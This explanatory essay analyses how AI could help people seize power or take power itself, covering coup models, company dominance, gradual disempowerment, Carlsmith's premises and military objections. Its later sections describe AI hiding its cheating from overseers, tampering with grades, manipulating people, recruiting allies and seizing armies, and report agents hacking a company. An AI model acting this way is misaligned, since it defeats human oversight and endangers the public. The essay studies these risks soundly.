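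We should estimate $r$ after the plotter has done his best to raise it. A general can't ask his officers a thousand times whether they would storm parliament without giving himself away, but someone with private access to a copy of the AI system could try a thousand versions of the order and use the one that worked, or retrain the system until it stopped refusing. Experiments on how often current models comply are a starting point for estimating $r$, but few give the person issuing the orders that much freedom.

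The model's weakest assumption is that the human units decide independently, since the units in Moscow in 1991 clearly influenced one another. One way to model this influence is to give the human units a shared mood. Each unit complies with probability 0.9 in a confident mood and 0.5 in a doubtful one. The two moods are equally likely, so the average is still 0.7. At the extreme, the human units either all comply, with probability 0.7, or all refuse. The table gives the plotter's chance of success in each case, for different numbers of machine units that always obey.

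| Machine units | Humans decide independently | Humans share a mood | Humans act as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 49% | 70% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Assuming that the humans act independently makes a coup with an all-human army look too difficult and exaggerates how much five machine units would help. If the humans all act the same way, five obedient machines make no difference because the plotter still needs the humans, but with eight he no longer does. The break-even value of $r$ for five machines on one system also rises, from 0.46 when the humans act independently to about 0.66 when they all act the same way.

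However, if everyone knows that half the army is certain to obey, the human units may expect the coup to succeed and join it. If this raised each unit's probability of complying from 0.7 to 0.9, five obedient machines would give the plotter a 99 per cent chance of success. Machines could therefore make soldiers less likely to refuse well before they replaced enough of them to make refusal irrelevant.

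### Could a company do it?

A company has no army, but it might not need one at first. Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI companies are now within a few months of one another. She expects those few months to matter much more if AI begins to speed up AI research, because the better AI that results would speed up the research again. Researchers call a rapid feedback loop of this kind an *intelligence explosion*. In an example with invented numbers, a company with a three-month lead is three units ahead if AI improves by one unit a month, but 60 units ahead if automated research raises the pace to 20 units a month.

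Cotra thinks that societies will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for instance to repair software faster than other systems can find its weaknesses, or to police drone use. If one company's AI were vastly better than the rest, only that company's own AI could defend against it. Police and armed forces would then depend entirely on that company. If its systems were loyal to the chief executive, Cotra writes, the US government would in effect consist of foreign double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best AI and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

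Great wealth would be another way to dominate a state. 80,000 Hours describes a country or company "outgrowing the world" by expanding faster than everyone else for long enough. If its initial share of world output is $s_0$, its output grows at rate $g$ each year and everyone else's grows at rate $h$, its share after $t$ years satisfies

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{1+g}{1+h}\right)^{t}.$$

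Suppose a company starts with 1 per cent of world output, more than any company has today, while the rest of the world grows by 5 per cent a year. If the company doubles its output every year, its share of world output passes 99 per cent after a little over 14 years. If it grows by 20 per cent a year, this takes about 69 years. Both calculations assume that nobody taxes the company heavily, copies its technology or takes it over in that time.

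Governments would have strong reasons to do all three. A company's data centres stand on some country's territory and its staff live under some country's laws, so the company would be most vulnerable while its power was still growing. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then decide what the most advanced AI systems are trained to value. That would prevent a coup by the company, but it would also make it much easier to give those systems a singular loyalty to the head of state.

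Cotra proposes two laws. One would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company could keep the best AI for itself. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Both would need an outside body to check compliance. She also considers keeping several companies level, but thinks this conflicts with preventing an AI takeover, because companies in a closer race have less time to make sure their systems stay under human control.

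### Losing power without a coup

Hadshar co-wrote the coup report, but she and Davidson disagree about how central power grabs are. She gives more weight than he does to wealth and to people's ability to understand what is going on. She describes to 80,000 Hours a future in which companies and governments with much larger AI workforces than anyone else turn the public against their opponents and offer other powerful actors deals in exchange for being left alone. She says she is "not centrally imagining" robot armies.

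Her example is a United States that still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of big technology companies' AI systems, which favour candidates the companies like. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete by promising larger payments from the government. Most people are getting richer and don't object. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and where investment goes, and shape what the public reads and believes.

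Hadshar expects something like this mainly because AI could make human labour worthless. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. She compares a state funded by AI with states funded by oil, many of which are undemocratic. By her very rough estimates, oil provides 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, which would be encouraging for other democracies. Or it may have done so because it depends less on oil, which would be discouraging if almost all revenue eventually comes from AI. There are too few of these countries to tell which explanation is right.

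Qureshi objected that democracies already give the vote to retired and unemployed people, so political rights don't depend on being useful to the economy. Hadshar agreed that values matter but doubts they are enough protection, because only a minority of the world's people live in democracies and beliefs could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. She expects governments to share out some of the new wealth, but people who depend on payments that a government could cut off have less power than workers who can refuse to work. Qureshi's objection is strongest for the near future, when pensioners and the unemployed will still live alongside a majority whose work the state needs, as they have in every democracy so far.

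Voters might still stop all this if they could see it coming. The 80,000 Hours profile, which Hadshar wrote, describes an invented scenario in which they don't. An AI company called Apex supplies a powerful US government council with its advisers and data systems. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict that the economy will collapse and China will overtake the United States, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger get persuasive arguments in its favour. By 2035 Apex and its partner are strong enough to seize the council openly but don't need to.

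Unlike the oligarchy Hadshar describes, the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without anyone plotting it. In their account, people keep institutions roughly aligned with their interests through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through the institutions' need for their work. AI could weaken both the controls and that need.

Suppose firms replace their staff with AI because they would otherwise lose to competitors that already have and go bankrupt. The state then collects less tax from workers and more from the owners of AI, so it listens more to the owners. It also automates its own offices and police, so unrest threatens it less. AI systems produce more of the news and entertainment that shape what people consider normal and how they view automation. Each change makes the others easier. Eventually the economy may be growing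 and the government running efficiently, while nobody, including ministers and chief executives, can redirect either towards what people need.

This could happen without a sudden leap in AI capabilities, even if each system did just what its owner asked. A persuasive leader might even find himself powerless, because a country that slowed down to protect its people would fall behind its rivals.

The slowness of the process may also weaken the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of two such scenarios, observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. People who lose their jobs might interrupt that progress while they can still vote and have some ability to strike. Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that fear of foreign rivals would weaken this resistance, and that people might not notice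 what they had lost until their leverage was gone. 80,000 Hours gives further reasons why power might stay widely spread: AI capabilities might level off, an intelligence explosion might be weak or never happen, and competition might leave many actors with equally good AI.

### Dependence on the people who run the machines

Autocrats have often had to choose between loyal subordinates and capable ones. A general who can win a war can also lead a coup, so many rulers have preferred mediocre men, even though their states were badly run as a result. In a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could ease this trade-off by helping a ruler watch his subordinates more closely or replace them.

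Closer surveillance of officials could remove a check on a leader's power. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) describes officials who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate as quiet protectors of democracy, and warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root them out unless democracies build new legal defences. But officials may resist the surveillance. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged about 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments found this intolerable and, under pressure from the bureaucracy, began to withdraw the system in 2019.

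Surveillance also makes mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that any system for predicting disloyalty needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If the threshold is low, the ruler punishes loyal people and creates new enemies, but if it is high, he misses real threats. As an invented example, suppose 100 of a state's million officials are plotting against the ruler. A system that catches 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will identify 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. If the ruler raises the threshold until only 0.01 per cent of innocent officials are flagged, he accuses about 100 of them but may catch only 30 plotters.

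A ruler who could identify every plotter would still need someone to arrest them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats still rely on coercion by people who can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a good reason to doubt that surveillance alone could free a ruler from needing followers, but it applies less to a ruler who can also replace the police with machines.

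Replacing people with AI has advantages for a regime even in ordinary jobs. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has boasted that some of its presenters are AI-generated, so they need no salary and nobody can arrest them. They also won't protest on air, as the Russian television editor Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

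Gunitsky and Schneier object that a ruler who relies on AI still depends on engineers to build, maintain and retrain it, and can't judge whether they are doing so honestly. They call these engineers the "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who came to install and depose emperors. The engineers could decide which threats the ruler hears about, delay an alert by a few hours or let a recognition system fail when it would help a rival. The Russian government seems aware that it depends on such people. When technology workers began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and exemptions from military service, and gave their firms tax breaks.

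Gunitsky adds that autocrats' praetorians will often be foreign, because most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, are due to operate the giant data centre central to the United Arab Emirates' AI plans. A foreign supplier has no faction at the ruler's court, much as foreign bodyguards had no local base, but the supplier's government can cut off the service. In June 2026 a US export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company withdrew the models from all users until the government lifted the order at the end of the month.

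More autonomous AI would shrink the group of engineers too. Gunitsky and Schneier's argument applies to AI that needs human staff, and Gunitsky expects AI to need them for the foreseeable future. The Forethought report is about AI that can do AI research, which could presumably also maintain and retrain its successors. A ruler could then dismiss most of his engineers and use other AI systems to watch the rest. Even before that, a hundred engineers would be easier to pay, watch and threaten than an army of a hundred thousand, although they would also find it easier to conspire. The two accounts may therefore describe different stages, in which a ruler first comes to depend on engineers instead of soldiers and then needs fewer engineers as AI takes over their work.

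A ruler who dismissed the last people able to understand his AI systems would depend on the systems themselves. Political scientists call a related problem the competence-control dilemma. People delegate work to capable agents, but an agent who knows far more than they do is hard to monitor or overrule. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies the dilemma to public administration, where even technically trained officials struggle to check how an AI system reaches its decisions. It would be worse for a dictator who had removed every independent expert.

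*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states have relied on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which don't motivate machines, and they have no effective way to punish a machine that disobeys. They would also have more unemployed and resentful citizens. But a machine can carry out orders without feeling loyal. The ruler needs developers to make AI systems that reliably do what he wants, including in situations that nobody has tested. 80,000 Hours suggests that some people might hold back from using AI to seize power if they feared it could turn on them.

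## How AI systems could take power for themselves

The argument that AI could turn on its owners has four steps. First, developers build AI systems that plan and act better than people do. Second, some of these systems end up with goals that nobody intended. Third, these systems try to get power because it would help them achieve almost any goal. Fourth, the people who could stop them fail to do so.

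In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers only whether AIs would win. He argues that they could defeat the combined forces of the whole world, meaning kill, enslave or confine everyone, if they had that goal "for whatever reason". He sets aside subtler kinds of manipulation. The reason could be a dictator's order or an accident in training, so his argument supports fears of a human takeover as much as fears of an AI takeover. An argument that AIs would take power for themselves must also explain where the goal comes from.

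### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he circulated in 2021 and published in 2022. The premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to account in their plans for how gaining or losing power over people would affect those objectives.

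He estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones did.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
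| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

In a March 2022 talk on the report, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith explained existential risk as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future and everything the human species might do with it. Multiplying the six numbers gives the chance of such a catastrophe by this route:

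$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

He raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

Carlsmith's argument depends on unsafe systems looking good enough for somebody to deploy, and he doesn't claim that safe systems are impossible to build. A company would presumably not release an AI if it could see that the AI would try to seize power. In *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, Karnofsky describes how unsafe systems might be deployed anyway. He expects some warning signs, but thinks they could be confusing and ambiguous if AIs hide the behaviour that would give them away. He also thinks companies would face strong pressure to release their products quickly.

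The premises about feasibility and incentives are easier to defend now than in 2022, because companies already compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Most disagreement is about whether such systems would seek power and whether they would succeed.

### When seizing power would be worth the risk

An AI that proves theorems and an AI that sells shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither could do its job if someone switched it off. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same means.

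However, power can be useful without being worth trying to seize. A shoe company would sell more shoes if it controlled the government, but its managers don't plan coups, partly because they would probably fail and go to prison. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI would have to weigh the benefits of power against the risks of trying to take it.

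A simple inequality shows why this matters. Let $S$ be how well a successful takeover would serve the AI's goal, $F$ how well a failed attempt would serve it, and $B$ the best the AI could do while staying within its limits. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it serves the goal better than staying within limits when

$$pS + (1-p)F > B, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{B-F}{S-F}.$$

Suppose an AI values a successful attempt to take power ($S$) at 100 and a failed one ($F$) at 0. If it can get only 10 by behaving well, it has a reason to try once its chance of success passes 10 per cent. If it can get 80, it has no reason to try until that chance passes 80 per cent. But if success is 99 per cent certain, almost any AI with an unintended goal has a reason to try, however well people treat it. If an AI has also been trained not to lie or kill in pursuit of its goal, it would need a higher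 chance of success before it had a reason to try.

The inequality also applies to people. A general planning a coup weighs the chance of power against the risk of prison and the loss of a comfortable career. Societies keep most generals loyal partly by making $B$ high and $p$ low, and developers could try to do the same for AI. But $p$ depends on how capable the AI is compared with everyone else, and developers are working to make it more capable.

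Developers also can't test the case they care about most, in which an AI has a real opportunity to take over. Carlsmith's 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, concentrates on this highest-stakes version of the alignment problem. Developers can observe the AI only when it has no such opportunity, and must hope it will behave the same way when it does. Observing a general in peacetime has a similar limitation, but people have centuries of experience with generals and very little with AI.

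Some critics reject the idea that AI could have goals of its own. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, argues that there is little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. It does not take seriously the suggestion that AI is close to consciousness or to acting in its own interests, but it accepts that governments and criminals could use AI to do terrible damage.

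The argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious, though. A chess program has no feelings about losing, but it still blocks attacks on its king because its programmers built it to choose moves that lead to a win. An AI could resist correction in the same sense if training had favoured plans that lead to a high score. The useful part of the objection is that today's training may not produce goals stable and far-reaching enough to support years of plotting.

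### How training could produce the wrong goal

Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, in an annual series hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano helped invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the technique that made ChatGPT possible. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the higher ratings. Developers now also train models on tasks that software can score, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

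Christiano argues that these methods produce models that pursue high scores, which isn't the same as doing what people want. If a model can get a better score by deceiving the person or program grading it, training rewards deception. Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but he says models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly.

The arithmetic of penalties shows how this could happen. Suppose honest work on a hard task earns 60 points and cheating earns 90, and a model loses 50 points if its overseers catch it. They catch open cheating 80 per cent of the time, so it earns 50 points on average, less than honest work. If they catch hidden cheating only 20 per cent of the time, it earns

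$$90 - 0.2 \times 50 = 80.$$

Training would then discourage open cheating and reward hidden cheating. A penalty of more than 150 points would make honesty the highest-scoring choice again, but if the model hid its cheating so well that overseers caught only 5 per cent of it, the penalty would have to exceed 600. Better detection therefore helps more than harsher punishment. The example assumes that the model tries hidden cheating at some point. Training can strengthen only behaviour the model tries, so a model that never cheats in hidden ways won't learn to do so.

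In Christiano's account, the risk of human interference connects cheating on a test to the much larger step of taking power. A model that has tampered with its own grades does better if nobody finds out and restores them. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that he said such systems would prefer that someone had hacked or manipulated everything humans rely on, or that fewer people were paying attention. He then describes an escalation in which AI takes control of a company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, until it has displaced humanity altogether. He thinks the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face followed almost the same course, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

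The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same argument in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If a task is hard enough, an AI's best option may be to take over the grading. If this would provoke a hostile response, the AI might compromise the whole company to prevent one, and might then keep expanding to protect what it had already done. In his milder scenarios, the AI might get its reward and lose interest, it might decide that the risks were too high, or people might notice in time to fix the problem.

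Those milder endings point to the weakest part of the argument, the assumption that the model's goal extends over time. A model that pursues a high score only on its current task has no use for a world government after the task ends. Permanent control becomes valuable only if the model has a longer-term goal, such as keeping its score high indefinitely. Training on long projects might produce such a goal, because a model that works on something for months has to protect its progress from interruptions, but Christiano's argument doesn't establish that it will.

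Christiano is also less certain of disaster than some. Yudkowsky and Soares subtitled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", and they look back on it with Sabien in a 2026 work of the same name (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). Christiano thinks the outcome depends on how fast developers move and what precautions they take. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that fixing faulty rewards and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will themselves help find a solution (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

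In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026), Christiano predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, so they will need AI to check other AI. If the checking systems have also learned to pursue approval, they may approve work that only looks safe.

### What advantages AI would have

Christiano's second lecture was about why such systems might win. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his projection that, if progress continues as it has since 2018, within four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He says AI systems are already good at complex cyber attacks, and that stronger ones could also manipulate people, invent weapons and take control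 of robots and other physical infrastructure.

The political part of his argument is less familiar than the part about hacking. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quotes him as saying an AI working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" and "play off humans with conflicting goals". He imagines a government taking drastic action to shut AI down. Ordinary people couldn't easily tell whether AI itself was causing the trouble or a government or technology company was abusing it, and the AI could add to their confusion.

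This is one reason he thinks people couldn't simply switch everything off. Many people would first have to agree quickly that they faced an AI takeover and not a human one. If half the country thinks the president is inventing a rogue AI as an excuse to seize emergency powers, some officials will refuse to help him. They might be right, since an ambitious president could tell that lie. Shutting off AI would also put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals kept using it.

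Christiano's list doesn't cover how an AI would combine these advantages, and critics of takeover arguments often complain that nobody describes the actual path. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman answers with a comparison to chess. Spectators can't predict a great player's moves, but they can see the player build a better position and later turn it into captures and checks. Shulman thinks people can similarly judge how effective hacking, control of robots and bargaining with human factions would be without knowing which software flaw an AI would use.

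But chess has fixed rules, and both players start with the same pieces. In a war between humans and AI, the humans would start with nearly all the weapons. Military experience is therefore relevant to whether an AI could turn a good position into victory.

### Could an AI seize an existing army?

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, writes that he is seriously concerned about AI agents that escape controls and hack companies, but doubts that they are forerunners of AI that overthrows governments by force. He quotes Ajeya Cotra's version of that scenario, in which a rogue swarm of agents gains control of an AI company and the development of its future models, and governments and armies come to depend on those models. He cites a LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, for a summary of similar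 accounts.

Steckler says AI could take over by force only if it wanted to, it could defeat or deter armies, and humans were careless enough to give it that power. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI would want to, and looks at three ways it might overcome an army: taking the army's weapons, building others, or convincing the army not to fight.

Stories about robot armies usually involve AI taking control of weapons that a military has already built. Steckler thinks the people who tell them overestimate how much of a modern army a computer can reach. The United States has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. Its warships, tanks and aircraft generally have human crews, are physically guarded and aren't connected to the internet. His own company had about $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance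 drones. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

Drones don't yet make it much easier for AI systems to take power for themselves. Most "AI-enabled" drones in service have human pilots and use AI built for particular jobs, not the general-purpose models that worry Christiano. Someone has to switch on a small drone by hand, and crews load larger attack drones onto launch catapults.

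For AI to seize an army, the army would first have to replace much of this equipment. Like Qureshi, Steckler points out that armies adopt new technology slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. In an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Steckler used autonomous drones as a case study and identified eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon is calling for.

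Others reply, as Hadshar did to Qureshi, that outside pressure could make armies hurry. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for human decisions in a crisis. Several governments have given assurances that humans will stay in control of nuclear launches. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. A weaker state losing ground might find automation especially attractive.

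Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, agrees about the direction but expects a much slower shift, taking decades. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that competition for speed would eventually push humans out of battlefield decisions, because war would move faster than people can think.

The danger of an AI seizing a robot army therefore depends on how fast AI progresses. If AI becomes vastly superhuman within a few years, as Christiano fears, most weapons will still need crews, so an AI would have few robots to seize. If progress takes decades, armies may have automated far more, but people will also have had decades to study the systems and add safeguards. The danger is greatest somewhere in between, or if an army starts automating late but does so quickly.

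Even a heavily automated army might be hard to capture all at once. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, warns that automation could eventually let a single hack, insider or misaligned system take control of a decisive share of the force. He proposes preventing this with safeguards borrowed from nuclear command, such as cryptographic proof that an order is genuine and limits on how much of the force any one part of the network can reach.

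Those limits could help a great deal. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over any particular control system. If every drone uses one system, it has a 10 per cent chance of getting them all. If the drones are divided among five systems that fail independently, its chance of getting all five is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. But the systems may not fail independently. They may share a software flaw, or the same training methods may have given them similar faults. Cotra raises a more troubling possibility, in which severely misaligned AIs running the American and Chinese militaries cooperate against both governments, even though their goals differ. Buying AI from several suppliers would protect an army much less if the suppliers' systems could strike a deal with one another.

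### Could an AI build its own weapons?

An AI that couldn't take existing weapons might make new ones. Steckler considers whether it could build autonomous factories, take over automated ones, or persuade human workers to do the manufacturing. Even with an excellent drone design, it would still need metal, machine tools and electricity. Steckler thinks that overcoming the physical bottlenecks would take substantial time, and that the world would become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

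Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics of rapid change have similar doubts, pointing out that even the best ideas have to go through procurement and production. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that attempts to neutralise nuclear deterrents could run into countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But some analysts fear that AI could favour attackers by making new biological weapons possible. Such weapons might need far less industry than a fleet of robots.

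An AI able to kill people could still need them in order to rule, however. It runs on data centres, which need power stations, spare parts and chip factories, and human workers keep all of these going. Until robots could do that work, an AI that killed or drove away the workers would soon stop running. It would therefore need people's cooperation, a need that has also constrained human rulers. This gives it a reason to wait and gives people some leverage in the meantime. A system that planned well would presumably understand this, so the absence of an early attack would be only weak evidence that it was harmless.

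Attacking from a distance has also been a poor way to gain control. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed yet again in the war on Iran, even with help from AI. That is a reason to doubt that drones could subdue a country by themselves, whether a human or an AI commands them.

### Could an AI persuade an army not to fight?

An AI might not have to defeat an army to take power if it can keep the army from resisting. Steckler describes AI threatening, extorting or cajoling political and military leaders until they order their forces to stand down. Alternatively, it could gain control of something so dangerous, such as the US nuclear arsenal, that resisting would seem too risky. The first approach works only if the leaders give in and their subordinates obey the order.

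Human allies matter most for getting past physical barriers. A locked gate and a missing internet connection can stop a hacker, but a soldier with the key could still open the gate if he believed he was saving his country. Christiano's human factions could supply such people, and some of them might not know they were working for an AI. Steckler's emphasis on physical barriers is therefore a strong answer to the idea that an AI could gain military power by hacking, but a weaker answer to the idea that it could do so by persuading people.

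It is also easier to get soldiers to do nothing than to get them to attack. An AI that wanted an army to stand down would benefit from the kind of hesitation that defeated the coup plotters in Moscow in 1991. Soldiers who are unsure who gave an order, or whether the government is telling the truth about the emergency, may wait to see what others do. But their hesitation might not last, because soldiers who realised that a machine was taking over their country would have much less reason to hold back than the Moscow units, which were avoiding firing on fellow citizens.

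An AI that took this route would behave more like a persuasive leader than like the commander of a robot army. It would need people to trust it, fear it or believe it would win.

### Do the obstacles add up?

Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any single obstacle, but he thinks a takeover is improbable because so many unlikely events would have to happen together. The strength of this argument depends on whether those events are linked.

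Suppose a takeover requires four steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all four succeed is about 6 per cent. Now suppose the AI is equally likely to be very capable, with a 90 per cent chance at each step, or fairly weak, with a 10 per cent chance. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance when considered by itself, but the chance that all four succeed is

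$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^4) \approx 0.33.$$

An AI clever enough to deceive its developers is probably also better than average at hacking an army and winning over its generals, so multiplying its chances of overcoming each obstacle as if they were unrelated will underestimate the danger. Carlsmith avoids this mistake in principle, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. But connections between the steps can also favour humans. If a clumsy early attempt alarms governments, every later step becomes harder, and Steckler expects people to grow more alert as AI causes more trouble.

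He also worries about the practical effect of takeover stories. Poorly controlled AI in military systems already poses large-scale threats, and he thinks many remedies for these would also reduce the more speculative dangers. Military officials who would dismiss a story about a robot uprising might still agree to test drones properly.

### How the premises compare with those of a human takeover

Whether people use AI to seize power or AI seizes it for itself, a takeover needs powerful AI and access to force, and whoever could intervene must fail to stop it. The two kinds of takeover differ mostly in where the goal comes from and who starts with access to weapons.

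| What has to happen | AI-enabled human takeover | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists | AI can do much of what seizing power requires | The same |
| Someone or something has a goal that calls for power | An ambitious person already has one | Training produces one by accident |
| AI serves that goal | The AI obeys the person and doesn't refuse or report the plan | The AI pursues its own goal and evades correction |
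| The attempt gains force | A head of state already has an army; a company's chief executive doesn't | The AI has to seize, build or neutralise one |
| The checks fail | Soldiers, officials, courts or rivals don't stop the person | Developers, armies and governments don't stop the AI |

Reasons to doubt rapid AI progress are also reasons to doubt a takeover, whether by people using AI or by AI acting on its own. Rendall and colleagues name the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) among what might be the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. If he is right, a company, or an AI that escapes its control, is less likely to become more powerful than every government. Rendall and colleagues think that if he is wrong, superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others, or could escape that state's control and become the dominant power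 itself. Production bottlenecks and the limits of air power also make both kinds of takeover harder.

The objection that AI has no goals of its own applies only to the risk of an AI takeover. If AI is merely a tool, Carlsmith's premises about unintended power-seeking fail. But a dictator's plan may become easier, because the AI wouldn't refuse orders.

Some of Steckler's military objections apply more strongly to an AI than to a president. Crews, guards and offline equipment stand in the way of an AI that has no legitimate authority over them. They hardly hinder a president, because the crews already take his orders and the guards let his officers in. People can stop him by refusing his orders, so slow automation protects against him as well as against AI, because it keeps many people in positions where they can refuse. The chief executive of an AI company is more like the AI, since he would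 also have to gain control of an army from outside it.

Commanders are also likely to favor only some of the safeguards Torges recommends. They have good reasons to want proof that orders are genuine and limits on the damage from a compromised system, because both protect their control from hackers and misaligned AI. They tend to resist rules that require a second person's approval or let subordinates refuse illegal orders, because those rules constrain the commanders themselves. Torges notes that these rules typically need the commander's agreement. An army could therefore become well protected against an AI takeover while remaining exposed to a power grab by its own commander.

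A human who uses AI to take power has to trust it to obey him. An AI acting on its own doesn't have this problem, although it might have a similar one with its successors. Copies of one AI might also coordinate with less fear of betrayal than human plotters, since they would probably share the same goal.

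## Which takeover would be worse, and how one could lead to the other

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Many people assume the opposite, because a human ruler would at least be human. Davidson calls the piece a rough research note and hedges most of its claims. He compares only how bad the two outcomes would be, so AI takeover could still deserve more attention if it is more likely or easier to prevent.

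### Why an AI might make a better ruler

Davidson argues that people fall well short of their own moral standards, while today's AI models are mostly patient, honest and kind. He thinks training explains the difference. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it. Selfish people still often benefit, because nobody can watch them all the time or read their thoughts. Developers choose what an AI model learns from, reward it for seeming helpful and considerate, and can monitor its actions and even its thinking much more closely.

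A chatbot's good behavior is weak evidence of how it would use absolute power, though. Davidson also posted his argument, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter there guesses that Anthropic's Claude is more altruistic than the median Western person in simulated games that test generosity, but adds that models have nothing at stake in these games, since they can't keep the money and would have no use for it. Another points out that people also talk more kindly than they act, and expects AI agents with human incentives to behave much as humans do.

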